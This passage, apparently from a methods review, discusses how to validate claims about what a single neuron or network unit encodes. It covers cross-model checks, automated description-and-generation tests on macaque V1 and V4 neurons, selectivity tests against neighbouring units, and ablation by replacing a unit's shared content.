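A third form of repetition is to test the images on another predictive model. Karantzas and colleagues did this for their V4 images, using a model with a different architecture that they had trained from scratch on the same recordings. Images with extreme predicted responses in the first model nearly always had them in the second. A quirk of one network is therefore an unlikely explanation, but both models could have learned the same error from the recordings.

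### Predicting responses to new inputs

A claim about what a unit responds to should predict its response to inputs that weren't used to form the claim. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) automated such a test for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. For each neuron, a predictive model picked the 15 photographs that should excite it most and the 15 that should excite it least. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote detailed captions and condensed each set into a short description. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions, and the predictive model estimated the neuron's response to them.

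In V4, pictures from the exciting descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Pictures from the suppressing descriptions put 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because words don't capture fine differences in orientation and spacing well.

These numbers are impressive for descriptions that nobody refined by trial and error. But the same predictive model chose the photographs and scored the new pictures, which no monkey saw, so the test could miss an error in the model. Lad and colleagues also aligned each picture with the neuron's preferred position, size and orientation, which the description alone would not supply.

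More importantly for unique content, the test checks only whether a description fits the target, so the label "brown antelope" would pass even if it fitted the neighbours equally well. Testing whether a description is selective for the target requires feeding the same new pictures to the neighbours. If pictures of "short curved horns" put the target's activation at the 97th percentile and its neighbour's at the 96th, the description has captured what the two units share. A selective description should produce high activation in the target and leave the neighbour near its median, across several pictures with different backgrounds.

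People could take the test too, using a slightly modified version of the two-square task of Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants would choose which of two photographs raises the target more relative to its neighbour. One group would see selective images, another ordinary synthesised images, and another the photographs at the top of the sorted list. If the first group did better, that would provide the direct evidence, so far missing, that people can learn something about a unit from selective images that they can't learn from simpler methods.

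### Removing the unit

The checks so far concern only what the target responds to. To investigate whether the rest of the network uses that information, one can remove the unit and see what changes.

Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure for this. In a layer as redundant as the one Doimo and colleagues studied, removing any one unit would hardly affect accuracy, whatever the unit conveys. A better test uses the inputs on which the target unit responds more strongly than its neighbours, and checks the outputs that should depend on that difference. In the antelope example, that means checking whether the network confuses hartebeest with impala after the unit is removed.

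A large loss after deleting a unit doesn't show that the unit had unique content, because deletion removes shared content too. Suppose the target computes $0.9n + 0.44u$, where $n$ is the neighbour's activation and $u$ is a signal uncorrelated with it. Setting the target to a constant removes both parts, while replacing it with $0.9n$ removes only the part the neighbour can't predict. If this replacement changes the outputs on photographs, the network was using the target's unique content. If it changes them only on the synthesised image, the separation is real but contributes little to how the network handles photographs. If the target depends non-linearly on its neighbours, the replacement formula has to be non-linear as well, or it will remove some shared content.

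The experimenter should make this measurement without retraining, because retraining adjusts the network's other weights and may hide the loss even if the network relied heavily on the missing unit before. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet to change which photographs most activated the channels of a whole layer, and it kept nearly all its accuracy.
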